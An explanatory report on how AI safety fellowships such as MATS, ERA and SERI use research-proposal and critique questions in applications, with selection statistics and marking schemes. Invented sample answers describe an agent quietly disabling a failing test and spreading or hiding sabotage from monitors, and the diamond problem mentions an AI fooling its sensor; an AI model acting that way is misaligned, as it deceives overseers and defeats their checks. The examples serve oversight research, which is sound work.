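# Application questions that ask AI safety candidates to propose research ideas or critique published work

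## What these questions ask and where they come in an application

An AI safety fellowship is a programme, usually funded and a few months long, in which a newcomer researches the risks of advanced AI under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the largest, had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 fellowship, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The fellowship ran full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. Its mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, research groups such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. One or more mentors lead each "stream", which has its own research agenda. They choose their own fellows and typically meet them for an hour or more each week. Anthropic also runs a four-month programme, which aims for each fellow to publish something, such as a paper.

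Fellowships often can't judge applicants by their papers, as a university department hiring a postdoc can, largely because they choose to accept people who haven't published. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes that take people from outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and most of them require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice from USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, says the Anthropic programme looks for strong Python programming and accepts people with no publications. In announcing its winter 2027 round, MATS said it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that more than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to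 a career in the field at the end of that programme.

A programme that wants to find good researchers among people who have done little research can't rely on their results, so it looks for judgement about which problems, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing, and when to stop. People in the field call this research taste. A CV gives only indirect evidence of it and a coding test gives hardly any, but a written answer about a research problem at least shows the candidate's reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sets applicants an unusually long task. He explains in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)* that it helps him find the best people, "not just those who look good on paper".

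### The kinds of prompt

The most common prompt is to propose a research idea, either by naming a direction or by writing anything from a paragraph to a few pages. The reviewer looks for someone who can find a problem worth working on and narrow it to something one person could do in a few months.

On other forms, candidates must criticise a paper, a post or a claim, which tests whether they can tell where the evidence stops supporting the conclusion. In a prediction prompt, candidates read about an experiment and predict its result. Answering well takes an accurate picture of how AI systems behave and a fair sense of how far to trust that picture. Prediction prompts seem to be rare. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes applying to seven programmes and mentions no such prompts.

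Some programmes, such as MATS in its 2026 research taste test, give candidates an invented research problem and ask them to suggest explanations and decide what to check first. This shows how candidates reason about a problem they could not have read up on beforehand.

The most demanding prompt is a small project, which shows whether the candidate can carry a question through to a result. Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, gave one applicant, yeedrag, five hours to take a topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. This kind of prompt overlaps with the others, because the candidate also has to propose an idea and should criticise it before working on it further.

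### Where the questions come

Candidates for most fellowships apply first to the fellowship and then to particular mentors, according to *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former MATS fellow's advice to programmes. The first form mostly covers background, motivation and views on AI safety. Research questions mostly come in the second, where the mentors who will supervise the work can set their own. SPAR, a similar programme that is online and unpaid, puts research questions in the first form because candidates apply directly to individual projects.

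Applicants spend most of their time on the second tier. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by a fellow accepted for autumn 2026 who had papers in mathematics and automated planning but no machine learning on the CV. The first form took this applicant about two hours. The applicant then had roughly a week to answer 14 questions from nine streams, which took 20 to 25 hours and about 4,500 words. Eight streams rejected the applicant. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, offered an interview, and the applicant thought the essay was the main reason.

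Answers can also come up later in interviews. The OpenAI interviewer raised the essay, and a Google DeepMind interviewer asked yeedrag about a proposal that yeedrag had not thought about in some time. An interview lets the mentor find out how much thought went into an answer, which the text alone may not show.

### How many apply, and how MATS chose in 2026

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. It is unclear whether entry became easier between 2025 and 2026, because the 4.3% counts everyone who entered the first stage, and the 2025 rate among people who completed every stage was about 7%. For later rounds, MATS says only that it selects about 4–7% of applicants, and its winter 2027 page doesn't give the number of applicants. According to yeedrag,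 SPAR accepted about 18% in autumn 2025, and ERA, a fellowship that interviews each shortlisted applicant for an hour, accepted perhaps 1%.

Most of what outsiders know about how the summer 2026 round worked internally comes from the MATS selection analysis (2026), a website of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It draws on individual application records and mentors' ratings of past fellows, and it recommends changes for the autumn round. The site lists no author and looks like an internal working document produced with an AI assistant. Its technical notes mention "project memory", and *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one of the 31 analyses, cites a file named CLAUDE.md, the usual name for the instructions that Anthropic's coding assistant reads. MATS's public pages for applicants do not mention the site, and it is unclear whether MATS meant outsiders to see it.

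There are still reasons to take the numbers seriously. The cohort size matches what MATS has said in public, and the taste test the site describes resembles the one the autumn 2026 fellow took. Programmes also publish little that could replace the site as a source. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of what such organisations disclose, found that the best-funded ones tended to share the fewest details.

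But the site contains mistakes. Its page *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but the table above that claim shows the share falling from 44% to 35%. The same table shows the share with doctorates dropping from 28% to 8% in a single round, in a column that adds up to only 75%, so a quarter of the entries are probably missing. Two other pages give the number of empirical-track applicants in the final stage as 638 and 791, apparently because they define the stage differently. The tables are more trustworthy than the commentary, though small differences in their figures should be given little weight.

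The summer 2026 round had three stages. The counts below come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another page on the site.

| Point in the process | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| A stream invited, tested or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
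| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In Stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks. A language model then removed applicants clearly below a minimum bar. It also rated every pairing of applicant and stream on a four-step scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject", and the streams received these ratings as advice (*How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*). The advice was useful mainly for ruling people out. The site's summary, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, reports that streams almost never ranked applicants the model recommended rejecting, and ranked only about 3% of those it recommended advancing.

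Stage 2 made the largest cut, removing 1,187 people. A language model marked the materials of every applicant who reached this stage against written rubrics. On the empirical track, for people who want to run experiments on AI systems, those marks were combined into a single weighted score for research skills, technical execution and soft skills.

People took over in Stage 3. Applicants chose streams, and each stream reviewed its applicants, often with a work test or an interview, and drew up a ranked list. All 189 people on at least one list, and no one else, received either an offer (126) or a place on the waiting list (63).

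Before 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants, so the mentors who set the questions also screened the applicants. For the cohort before this one, MATS kept that arrangement and added a partial central review, which *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* describes as graded by humans. MATS probably centralised review further because it was growing. Completed applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210 between that cohort and this one, and MATS was moving to three fellowships a year. In February, it advertised for someone to centralise evaluation as far as possible and to create "high-signal work tests" (MATS, *Program Talent Manager*, 2026).

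Central review worked against the people whom research questions are supposed to help. Before a mentor read anyone's research idea, the process had already removed 64% of the applicants, largely based on a model's reading of their CVs. Someone with a good idea but nothing on their CV to show for it could well be rejected before any mentor asked for the idea. Records are informative, since the MATS analysis found that publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts. But screening on them probably excluded some people whom mentors would have wanted. MATS added 118 applicants to Stage 3 despite their low composite scores, and streams ranked 11% of them, compared with 24% of everyone in that stage.

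Later application cycles test research reasoning at a somewhat earlier stage. On the winter 2027 empirical track, MATS uses standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill in Stage 2, before candidates choose streams. Mentors still ask their own questions after that.

### Reading the numbers

Three statistical ideas come up repeatedly in the evidence on whether any of this works.

AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, here the applicants whom streams ranked and those whom no stream ranked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose ten people apply, each with a different score from 1 to 10, and streams rank the ones who scored 10, 8 and 6. There are 21 ways to pair a ranked applicant with an unranked one. The applicant who scored 10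 outscored all seven unranked applicants, the one who scored 8 outscored six, and the one who scored 6 outscored five. That is 18 of the 21 pairs, for an AUC of 0.86.

If only the top five had reached the streams and the streams had made the same choices, the unranked people still in the comparison would be those who scored 9 and 7. The 10 is higher than both, the 8 is higher than one and the 6 is higher than neither, so the AUC would be 3 out of 6, or 0.5. The score would look no better than chance, though neither the scores nor the decisions had changed. This effect is called range restriction. A score looks weaker among people already selected on it because the selection has removed most of the differences in score.

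The composite score shows the same pattern. Its AUC for predicting who got ranked was 0.82 among all empirical-track applicants and 0.68 among those who reached Stage 3. The first figure overstates how well the score predicts mentors' preferences, because a low composite kept most applicants from reaching the streams, and applicants must be reviewed by a stream to be ranked. The second probably understates it, for the reason just given. The true figure most likely lies between the two.

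Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). For example, if five applicants rank first to fifth on a form and then second, first, third, fifth and fourth, respectively, on a practical test, four of them have moved by one place. The squares of those differences add up to 4. The usual formula multiplies this sum by 6, divides by 5 × (5² − 1) = 120, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.8, a close match.

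Real selection data rarely come near that. The correlation between the composite and the number of streams that ranked an applicant was 0.25. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave some Stage 3 applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that they had designed independently of MATS's rubrics. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between composite and task score (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26) among the 87 people who completed the task. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the near-zero correlation is only weak evidence that the composite misses engineering skill, but it is no evidence that the composite captures it.

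Almost all the summer 2026 figures also use the same outcome, whether a stream ranked the applicant, which reflects a mentor's possibly poor choice. Across three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test MATS has long used, predicted who got in (AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78) but had about zero correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. Range restriction could explain part of that gap, since MATS had partly selected those fellows on the test. When the analysis appeared in May, mentors had not yet rated any of the summer 2026 fellows' work, so the same comparison was not possible for them.

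## The questions MATS mentors write themselves, 2022 to 2026

When MATS first opened applications, in summer 2022, it asked each of its six mentors to write questions that would identify people they would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer all of each mentor's questions. In its announcement for the winter 2022 round, which had 17 mentors, MATS warned of "potentially hard" questions and said that one strong application could be worth more than several moderate ones. Mentors have written their own questions ever since, though what they ask for has changed considerably.

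### What mentors have asked

*My SERI MATS application* preserves some of the summer 2022 questions, along with an accepted applicant's almost unedited answers. One mentor, Alex Gray, asked applicants to "pick a risk that might be present" in future systems built on very large language models. They then had to explain why it could matter greatly, show the failure in a model of the time such as GPT-2, design a measure of progress, say how they would spend $10,000 on useful data, and suggest a technique that would improve the measure.

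Most people who apply to an AI safety programme can name a risk, but fewer can propose a benchmark that measures it. Gray's sequence of questions shows where a candidate's answers drift from the risk they named. This applicant imagined a monitor that reads descriptions of a model's thoughts and flags harmful ones. The risk was that the monitor would miss harmful thoughts. But the benchmark measured how well models paraphrase, the $10,000 went on a collection of paraphrases, and the proposed technique trained a model to paraphrase more. The applicant eventually conceded that doing better on the benchmark would not solve the risk. MATS accepted this person anyway, perhaps because of answers to other mentors.

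Leo Gao asked why a particular fix fails in a well-known report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. The question mostly tests whether the candidate has read and understood the report. A third set of questions needed almost no background in AI safety. Given several classifiers that tell pictures of huskies from those of lions, applicants had to define a new one that is also accurate but "independent" of the others, meaning it relies on different features. They then had to turn the definition into something a neural network could learn from.

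The question tests whether candidates can make a vague idea precise. The obvious requirement, that the new classifier's scores be uncorrelated with the old ones, fails on the labelled pictures because any two accurate classifiers will agree about most of them. A candidate who notices this will look instead at how the scores vary among the huskies alone and among the lions alone, or will use the unlabelled pictures supplied with the question.

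For winter 2022, Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar set problems that they described as basically research questions. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces them in full. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. Applicants had to attempt at least one of two problems. In one, they chose a published proposal for making AI safe, described the training process, and worked through two or three arguments that it would end in disaster. For each argument, they had to say what would go wrong and where the argument was weak. They then had to suggest a way round one of the arguments. The suggested lengths total 700 to 950 words, not counting an optional part.

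In the other problem, applicants had to describe a scheme for producing an AI with the goal of maximising the amount of diamond in the universe, a much simpler goal than human values. They could assume an infinitely fast computer. Soares and Hebbar explained that the question was largely "to test your ability to think concretely". They wanted detailed pseudocode, because "verbal descriptions often hide the true difficulty of specifying a component".

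A candidate who proposes rewarding the AI for making diamond has to write the code that counts the diamond. A sensor can count it, but then the AI may get the most reward by fooling the sensor. If the program instead counts diamond in its own model of the world, the candidate has to say how it finds diamond there. Soares and Hebbar also asked for failed ideas and told applicants not to worry about polish, so an applicant with no solution could do well by explaining honestly why nothing worked.

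Another of their problems asked applicants to summarize long technical posts in under 100 words each. They said this was mainly to find good "distillers", people who explain other people's research clearly, so they were probably using one form to look for two kinds of fellow.

By contrast, Ethan Perez, who works on misbehaviour in language models at Anthropic, set applicants 12 required and seven optional short questions, followed by a coding challenge of up to 90 minutes. The page for his MATS stream, *Aligning Language Models*, is undated but probably comes from 2023 or 2024. It lists five of the questions, most of them practical. Perez asked applicants for the percentage chance that they would want to keep working with him full-time after the programme, and he sought people who put it at 25% or more. He also asked which programming languages they knew and how many hours they had spent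 on each.

Only one of the five questions comes close to testing research judgement. Applicants describe, in three to five sentences, "an area of technical work right now you're most interested in or excited about". The limited attention to research judgement fits the job. Perez expected most fellows to learn to carry out a project he had already defined, so programming speed would have mattered more to him than the ability to propose research. He said he might be more flexible with people who had led at least two machine learning projects.

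In a 2026 stream on economic disempowerment, the worry that people will lose economic power as AI takes over their work, the mentors offer three project proposals. According to MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, applicants must either "sharpen these proposals into a more specific question incorporating their own interests" or propose a project of their own. The first option separates people who can narrow a topic from people who restate it at greater length. It is also fairer to outsiders than an open-ended prompt, since everyone can see what the mentors care about, and the answers should be easier to compare.

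For its most recent round, MATS says stream questions are usually short, though some streams may ask for a longer research proposal. The autumn 2026 fellow who applied to nine streams and got one place found that mentors most often asked about a research direction the applicant would like to pursue.

Few mentors now set anything like the diamond problem, probably in part because there are so many applicants. Some of the invitations that one applicant received in 2024 included the odds, for example nine interviews and one place for 200 candidates. If each candidate had written 500 words, the mentor would have had 100,000 words to read.

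### How mentors judge the answers

MATS publishes no marking scheme for stream questions, and many mentors probably don't use one. For winter 2026, MATS told applicants that each mentor would judge them primarily on their application to that mentor's stream, but could also see what they had written for other streams. One mentor who has reviewed applications advises people to assume that the first reading will take only a few minutes. The mentor also considers having the right skills, and showing clear evidence of them, more important than any advice about writing.

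Mentors who publish criteria differ a lot in what they look for. Lee Sharkey, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at the company Goodfire, lists scientific background, quantitative skill, engineering skill, safety research interests and conscientiousness on MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, and calls the list a guide, "not a score sheet". A research idea is direct evidence of safety research interests and perhaps some evidence of scientific background, but it is little evidence of whether someone will finish a project. A summer 2026 mentor in agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical field, told applicants through MATS that fit is roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", but added that someone with great depth in one and little of the other could still be an acceptable fit.

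Mentors also differ in whether they would let the applicant carry out the idea. Those in the economic disempowerment stream expect fellows to arrive with a conviction about where to start, so the answer is the first draft of a real plan, though the mentors still have to approve the project. In other streams, the question is often just a test. A Google DeepMind mentor told MATS applicants that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea". On an older MATS page, *AI Evaluations*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, was willing to consider applicants' own proposals but called his bar for them "extremely high". He expected everyone to end up on one of his three projects.

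Anthropic's mentors share a single application. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows in that stream hear project pitches once the programme starts, can pitch their own, and spend about a week trying projects out before they give their preferences. By then, whatever they wrote in the application will be months old. These mentors can therefore reward good reasoning about a project nobody will run, while a mentor who has to supervise the applicant's idea for ten weeks also needs to like it.

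### Two applicants who drew opposite conclusions

An applicant to MATS 6.0, the summer 2024 cohort, wrote answers for 13 of the 40 mentors, and three of those 13 offered an interview. The applicant had 12 interviews in all and five acceptances, which was unusual for that cohort. They accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had not had time to answer, but later turned MATS down for another opportunity. The whole process took 31 hours.

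The mentors' questions in that round covered experience, follow-up research to earlier papers, and conceptual problems in AI alignment. Some mentors asked for an experiment in a code notebook. The applicant concluded that written answers mattered less than expected. Relevant research on the CV seemed to matter more, and coming up with good ideas was a major part of the interviews.

The numbers give this some support. Nine of the 12 interviews came from mentors outside the group of 13 for whom the applicant had written answers, though a few mentors sent further questions by email. At most 27 mentors were outside that group, so at least a third of them offered an interview, compared with 23% of the 13. But mentors who set no questions presumably relied on CVs, and this applicant's was strong. It included work on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, and on evaluations at METR,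 a group that measures how well AI systems act on their own. Mentors were most interested in those two projects, and much less interested in the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception.

The autumn 2026 fellow, who wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, had the opposite impression. The applications led to one interview, which the fellow attributes mainly to the essay. The fellow thinks essays matter a great deal for people with little background in AI safety.

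Mentors may look first for relevant research and rely on written answers when they find none, which would reconcile the two cases. The 2024 applicant had such research and could skip a mentor's questions. The 2026 fellow had none, so the essay was the only evidence of how they would think about AI safety research.

MATS had rejected the 2024 applicant in earlier rounds, and the applicant came to think the problem had been a lack of exciting safety research rather than too few applications. A few mentors have even made publications a requirement. According to MATS, Steven Basart of the Center for AI Safety wanted applicants who had co-authored a paper at a leading machine learning conference, so a good essay presumably could not make up for not having one.

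But the explanation has problems. The autumn 2026 fellow's record was not really thin. It included three papers, one of them with a well-known mathematician, and an internship at a large technology company. The claim about the essay also rests mostly on the interviewer having brought it up, which an interviewer might do with any applicant's essay. Another applicant, who tried seven programmes including MATS's winter 2026 round, had a comparable record, with one first-author paper outside safety and a summer job testing AI systems for weaknesses. That person spent 13 hours on MATS stream applications and got no interview. The only response was a work test on writing a research proposal, which came from a mentor the person had not applied to and did not lead to an offer.

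Effort could explain the difference just as well. The 2024 applicant logged six or seven hours on written questions from 13 mentors, or about half an hour each, while the 2026 fellow spent more than two hours on each stream. Quick answers may not help any applicant much, whatever their CV. The process also changed between the two rounds. In 2024, applicants answered mentors' questions after filling in a short background form. By 2026, MATS screened applicants centrally first, so mentors were choosing among people whose records had already passed, and the essays may have mattered more.

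Two accounts are too few to settle this. Chance could easily produce the gap between three interviews from 13 sets of answers and one from nine. Both writers also got offers, and people who wrote careful essays and heard nothing are less likely to publish an account. A proper test would need someone to mark all the answers to one stream's question without seeing the CVs. If the explanation is right, those marks should predict the mentor's ranking better among applicants without relevant research than among those with it.

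Even if essays matter, it is unclear how applicants should divide their effort among streams. MATS advised applicants that a strong response typically takes 45 to 90 minutes and that applying to more streams doesn't improve results much. The autumn 2026 fellow, who needed closer to two hours for a strong response, regretted ignoring this advice and recommends applying to three to five streams. The fellow wrote about 1,000 of their 4,500 words for a Meta stream they weren't very excited about.

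Figures from SPAR, an online programme, give less reason to avoid applying to many projects. SPAR says it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The overall chance rises even though the chance per application falls from about 9% to about 5%, if we take the middle of each range and treat the applications as independent. People who apply to more projects may also be keener or better qualified.

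In MATS's summer 2026 round, 108 people accepted a place. Of these, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 24 joined one they had ranked fourth or lower (MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*). If those 24 had applied only to their top three streams, they would have needed better answers to those streams' questions to get in. Most applicants have jobs or courses and about a week to write, so questions that take hours of thought also favor applicants with more free time.

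### How interviewers follow up

A mentor can test a written answer in an interview by asking for the next step. The 2024 applicant's interviews mostly lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the most common topic was ideas for a question the mentor was planning to research. The mentors often then asked the applicant to make an idea more concrete. None asked the applicant to describe overcoming a challenge or to recite a formula.

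The autumn 2026 fellow's OpenAI interview began with a short presentation of a paper, then moved on to research interests, where the essay came up. The fellow had spent a long time reading the interviewer's earlier papers, which were never discussed, and too little rereading the essay. The 2024 applicant made much the same mistake, and found that some mentors' current interests were unrelated to their published work. Both accounts suggest that developing an idea is a better use of time than studying the mentor.

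The winter 2026 applicant had a harder time in a Google DeepMind interview for the Astra fellowship. After about seven minutes on a coding problem, the interviewer turned to a research proposal from the application that the applicant had half forgotten. The applicant felt horrible afterwards and called it a big blunder. The interview still led to a place with a different mentor.

That outcome suggests that the interviewer cared about more than how well the applicant remembered the proposal. It also shows a weakness of follow-up questions. They help identify copied ideas because applicants usually can't extend an idea they haven't thought through, but weeks can pass between the form and the interview, and an applicant who has written 14 answers may have forgotten the details of a genuine one. An interviewer could easily address this by saying in the invitation which answer they want to discuss.

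### A weak and a strong answer to one prompt

The autumn 2026 fellow advises applicants to propose original research ideas and describe them in detail. The fellow wrote one essay for Anthropic on a technique that everyone was discussing at the time, and later considered this a mistake because so many other applicants would have chosen it. The fellow also advises against proposing a follow-up that a paper itself suggests, since this shows no original thought. In the OpenAI essay, the fellow described which models to use, how to evaluate them, and how intermediate results would change the plan.

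The following example is invented, including both answers. Suppose a stream asks applicants to describe a research direction and the first experiment they would run. A weak answer might be:

> I would like to work on monitoring AI agents. As agents take on longer tasks, people can't read everything they do, so monitors must catch harmful behaviour. Recent papers show that monitors work well in some settings but may not generalise. I would test a range of monitors on more models and tasks, find out where they fail, and use the results to build more robust ones.

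A strong answer to the same prompt might be:

> An agent's log can be too long for a monitor to read, so a developer may have another model summarise it first. I want to know whether summaries lose the evidence of sabotage. I would collect 200 logs of coding tasks, and in 100 of them the agent would quietly switch off a failing test. One monitor would score three versions of each log: the full text, a one-page summary, and the summary with the key step pasted in word for word. For each version, I would set the alarm to flag 5 of the 100 logs without sabotage, then count how many sabotaged logs it catches. If the summary does about as well as the full log, I would shorten it until it fails, or drop the idea. If it does much worse and pasting in the step closes the gap, the summariser is leaving out evidence, and I would work on its instructions. If pasting in the step doesn't help, the monitor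 probably needs the context, and I would test how much.

The weak answer contains no errors, but hundreds of applicants could have written it, and many papers already suggest "more models and more tasks" as their own follow-up. The strong answer identifies one place where monitoring could fail unnoticed. Somebody may already have studied it, and a mentor in the area would know, but the applicant has at least found a question more specific than the topic.

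The strong answer has enough detail for a reader to check the plan. A reader can work out that a drop from 80 sabotaged logs caught to 50 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a drop to 75 could. Each result also leads to a different next step, including giving up. The weak answer has nothing to check, and the applicant would learn little from the experiment. They plan to build better monitors if the current ones fail on some tasks, but don't say what they would do otherwise.

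The strong answer does draw on knowledge as well as judgement. Its author knows that monitors have false alarms and that a fair comparison holds the false alarm rate constant. A good mathematician new to the field might have had the same idea but left that out.

The experiment also has a flaw that an interviewer could ask about. Honest logs contain no sabotage to paste into their summaries. If the applicant pastes nothing into them, the monitor could learn to raise the alarm whenever a summary quotes a step word for word, and the third version would look better than it is. A candidate who understands the experiment can fix this during the interview by proposing to paste an ordinary step into each honest log's summary.

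## Short research proposals: the ERA Fellowship's list of questions and MATS's marked research plans

A mentor who reads one good proposal can't tell whether the applicant often has good ideas or had only one, perhaps with a supervisor's help. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, once avoided this problem by asking most applicants for several research questions.

According to ERA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*, the application would test research taste in one of two ways. Applicants who already had a proposal or a specific project in mind could submit that, though ERA didn't expect this of most people. The rest would propose three to five research questions and briefly justify each by its relevance to reducing extreme risk from AI. Successful applicants from both groups would develop a full proposal with a mentor before the fellowship began.

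The page is undated, but it probably describes ERA's 2023 or 2024 round, because some of its sample projects come from the 2022 and 2023 rounds of AI Safety Camp, another programme for new researchers. ERA said its summer 2024 form consisted of short essay questions and should take about two hours. If the list was part of that form, applicants had at most 40 minutes for each question.

ERA told applicants that producing well-scoped projects is "half of the difficulty of solving the problem". That is a good reason to test for it, but scoping is hard to judge. Even ERA's own examples of good scoping include a project that few people could finish in a summer. The fellow would work out how a type of neural network searches for solutions, explore how to redirect the search, make sure the system is aligned with human preferences, and look for laws describing how all this changes with scale.

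ERA's process now relies more on interviews. For the winter 2027 round, ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes about two hours of short essay questions, an interview for roughly the top 20%, and a shorter second interview with a reference check. ERA develops project ideas with the fellows after making offers. The page doesn't include the essay questions, so the list may or may not still be among them. Opportunities Circle's listing, *Cambridge ERA AI Fellowship 2026 in UK*, tells applicants to present a clear and impactful research proposal, but listings sites are often unreliable about details.

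ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the programme values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else" and wants to see how applicants think, as well as what they conclude. A list of questions with one-line justifications gives applicants little room to show their reasoning, which may be one reason to prefer essays and interviews.

### What a list shows and what it leaves out

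Suppose two applicants each send three questions about overseeing AI agents (both lists are invented). One asks how to make agents safe, whether monitors can be reliable, and how companies should supervise agents. The other asks:

- Does a monitor catch less sabotage when the agent spreads it over several files?
- Do people who approve an agent's actions check less carefully after 50 harmless ones?
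- Does telling an agent about the monitor make it sabotage less, or just hide it better?

The second applicant's questions cover a monitoring model, the people who supervise the agent, and the agent itself, so this person probably has a picture of the whole system and can find weak points in different parts of it. A single proposal would not have shown that. Asking for five questions also lets a reader see when an applicant has written five versions of the same idea, which is a bad sign.

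The list also shows whether the applicant can scope more than one question. Someone who has spent months with a supervisor on a proposal may have a well-scoped project without knowing how to make another. The three questions above could each lead to a first result within weeks, although the one about human approval would be slower because it needs volunteers. An applicant who pointed that out would show the judgement ERA wanted.

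It is harder to judge how applicants rank their questions, because ERA didn't ask them to. They may put their best question first or list the questions in the order they thought of them. A programme could fix this by asking which question the applicant would start with and why. The reason would often be more informative than the questions, since deciding what to leave for later is a large part of research.

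Asking several questions also reduces the effect of luck. One idea might happen to match something the reader was already excited about, but all four are less likely to. The reader's biases still affect every answer, so a second reader would help more than a fifth question.

One weakness of lists is that applicants can easily collect questions from the "future work" sections of recent papers, and a reader would have to know the literature on each question to notice. A rejected applicant commenting on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* (2025) reported more than 3,000 applications for 30 places. At four questions each, ERA would have had more than 12,000 questions to check.

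A list also can't show whether the applicant could do the work. The second applicant's list doesn't show that they can program, know how to measure a monitor's performance, or would keep going after a month of bad results. A prepared proposal gives some evidence about methods, but it is also only a plan. Because ERA accepted either, its reviewers had to compare a proposal that might have taken weeks with a list written in an afternoon.

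### Stanford's 500-word proposals

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), whose name MATS originally carried, asked applicants to a ten-week summer programme for a research proposal of under 500 words. According to its undated guide for applicants, the proposal must contain a research question, a method for answering it, an argument that the project will help reduce the risk of global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts about the project.

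The main thing SERI adds to ERA's list is the method. SERI told applicants that a vague method makes it hard to be confident they will learn anything. Its example of a bad method is "I will use my studies of economics to answer my research question." In its good example, the applicant names a database of climate laws, says what they would record from it, and explains what they hope to learn.

SERI also wanted proposals to be narrow in scope. It told applicants that ten weeks is not enough to work out how humanity should govern all of AI, and that it was rarely excited by shallow overviews of problems that already have experts. It gave "What government policies would best reduce risks of pandemics?" as an example of a question that is not feasible, and building simple models of how crises escalate between countries as an example of a project that is.

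SERI used the argument about catastrophe both to filter by topic (health effects of climate change in California were out of scope) and to distinguish projects that would help reduce a risk from those that were only relevant to it. Applicants had to think about who would use the findings, what those people would decide differently, and how the research would reach them. Many academic proposals, including good ones, would fail this test.

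Asking applicants for their doubts takes little effort and is probably useful. An applicant might worry, for example, that the database misses informal agreements, and therefore plan to check a few countries by hand. That applicant has found a specific way the project could fail, while one who writes that ten weeks may be too short has learned nothing about the project.

SERI wrote much of this advice for people with little research experience, and it offered office hours for refining ideas. That helps outsiders, but it also means that a proposal partly shows how well the applicant followed the guide. Anyone can narrow a question after reading that it should fit in ten weeks, but applicants have to read existing research to avoid proposing a question that has already been answered. Several papers had already answered one of SERI's bad examples, about which institutions would better represent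 future generations.

### How MATS marks a research plan

ERA and SERI explained what they wanted but did not publish a marking scheme. MATS has published one, though it is for research plans that fellows write after they have been admitted and started work. The scheme still shows what a large fellowship looks for when it scores a research proposal.

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) sets out a marked assignment for the summer 2024 cohort. Fellows wrote two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours. They chose the project in consultation with their mentors, could get feedback from other fellows, and could submit one plan as a team. The plan covered the danger the project addressed, how the project might reduce it, what the fellow would do during the programme, and what might come afterwards.

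| Part of the plan | Points | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor (how AI could cause serious harm) | 20 | Does the plan explain how much the project could affect the risk, how feasible that is, and whether others neglect it? |
| Theory of change (how the work would lead to lower risk) | 40 | Is the mechanism reasonable? Does the plan state its assumptions, ways it could fail, and possible misuse of the results? |
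| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | Are the activities specific, achievable with the time and resources available, and on a timeline? Will they show whether the project succeeded? |

So 60 of the 100 points are for the case for doing the project, and 40 are for the project itself. There are no points for an original hypothesis or for an experiment whose result would be surprising. A plan could get most of the points for neglectedness by explaining that few people work on the problem, even if its approach is standard.

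The invented "strong answer" in the previous section, which proposed an experiment on summarised logs, would score badly under this scheme. It might get 25 or 30 of the 40 points for activities, since it's specific but has no timeline or planned paper. It would get very few of the other 60, because it hardly explains why missed sabotage matters. An applicant who wrote two pages about catastrophic risk and one vague paragraph about experiments could easily score higher.

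MATS chose these weights because it modelled the plan on a good application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that many fellows asked for money to continue their research. A funder choosing between very different projects needs to know why each one matters. A mentor who has already chosen the research area needs less of that explanation and more detail about the experiment.

The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports how ten MATS alumni graded an earlier cohort's plans, which had the same three parts with the same weights. The median scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat model, 32 out of 40 for each of the other parts, and 76 out of 100 overall. (Medians of the parts don't have to add up to the median of the total.) MATS concluded that most fellows can formulate and present a research plan effectively. That seems plausible, but the fellows had already been selected, had a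 mentor, and had done several weeks of work, so 76 isn't a useful benchmark for an applicant's proposal.

MATS used the grades to give fellows feedback and to help decide who could continue into an extension of several months. It also considered mentors' endorsements and whether fellows had found outside funding. It accepted 72% of the 50 people who applied for the extension. According to the handout for the following cohort, the mentor's assessment remained the main criterion.

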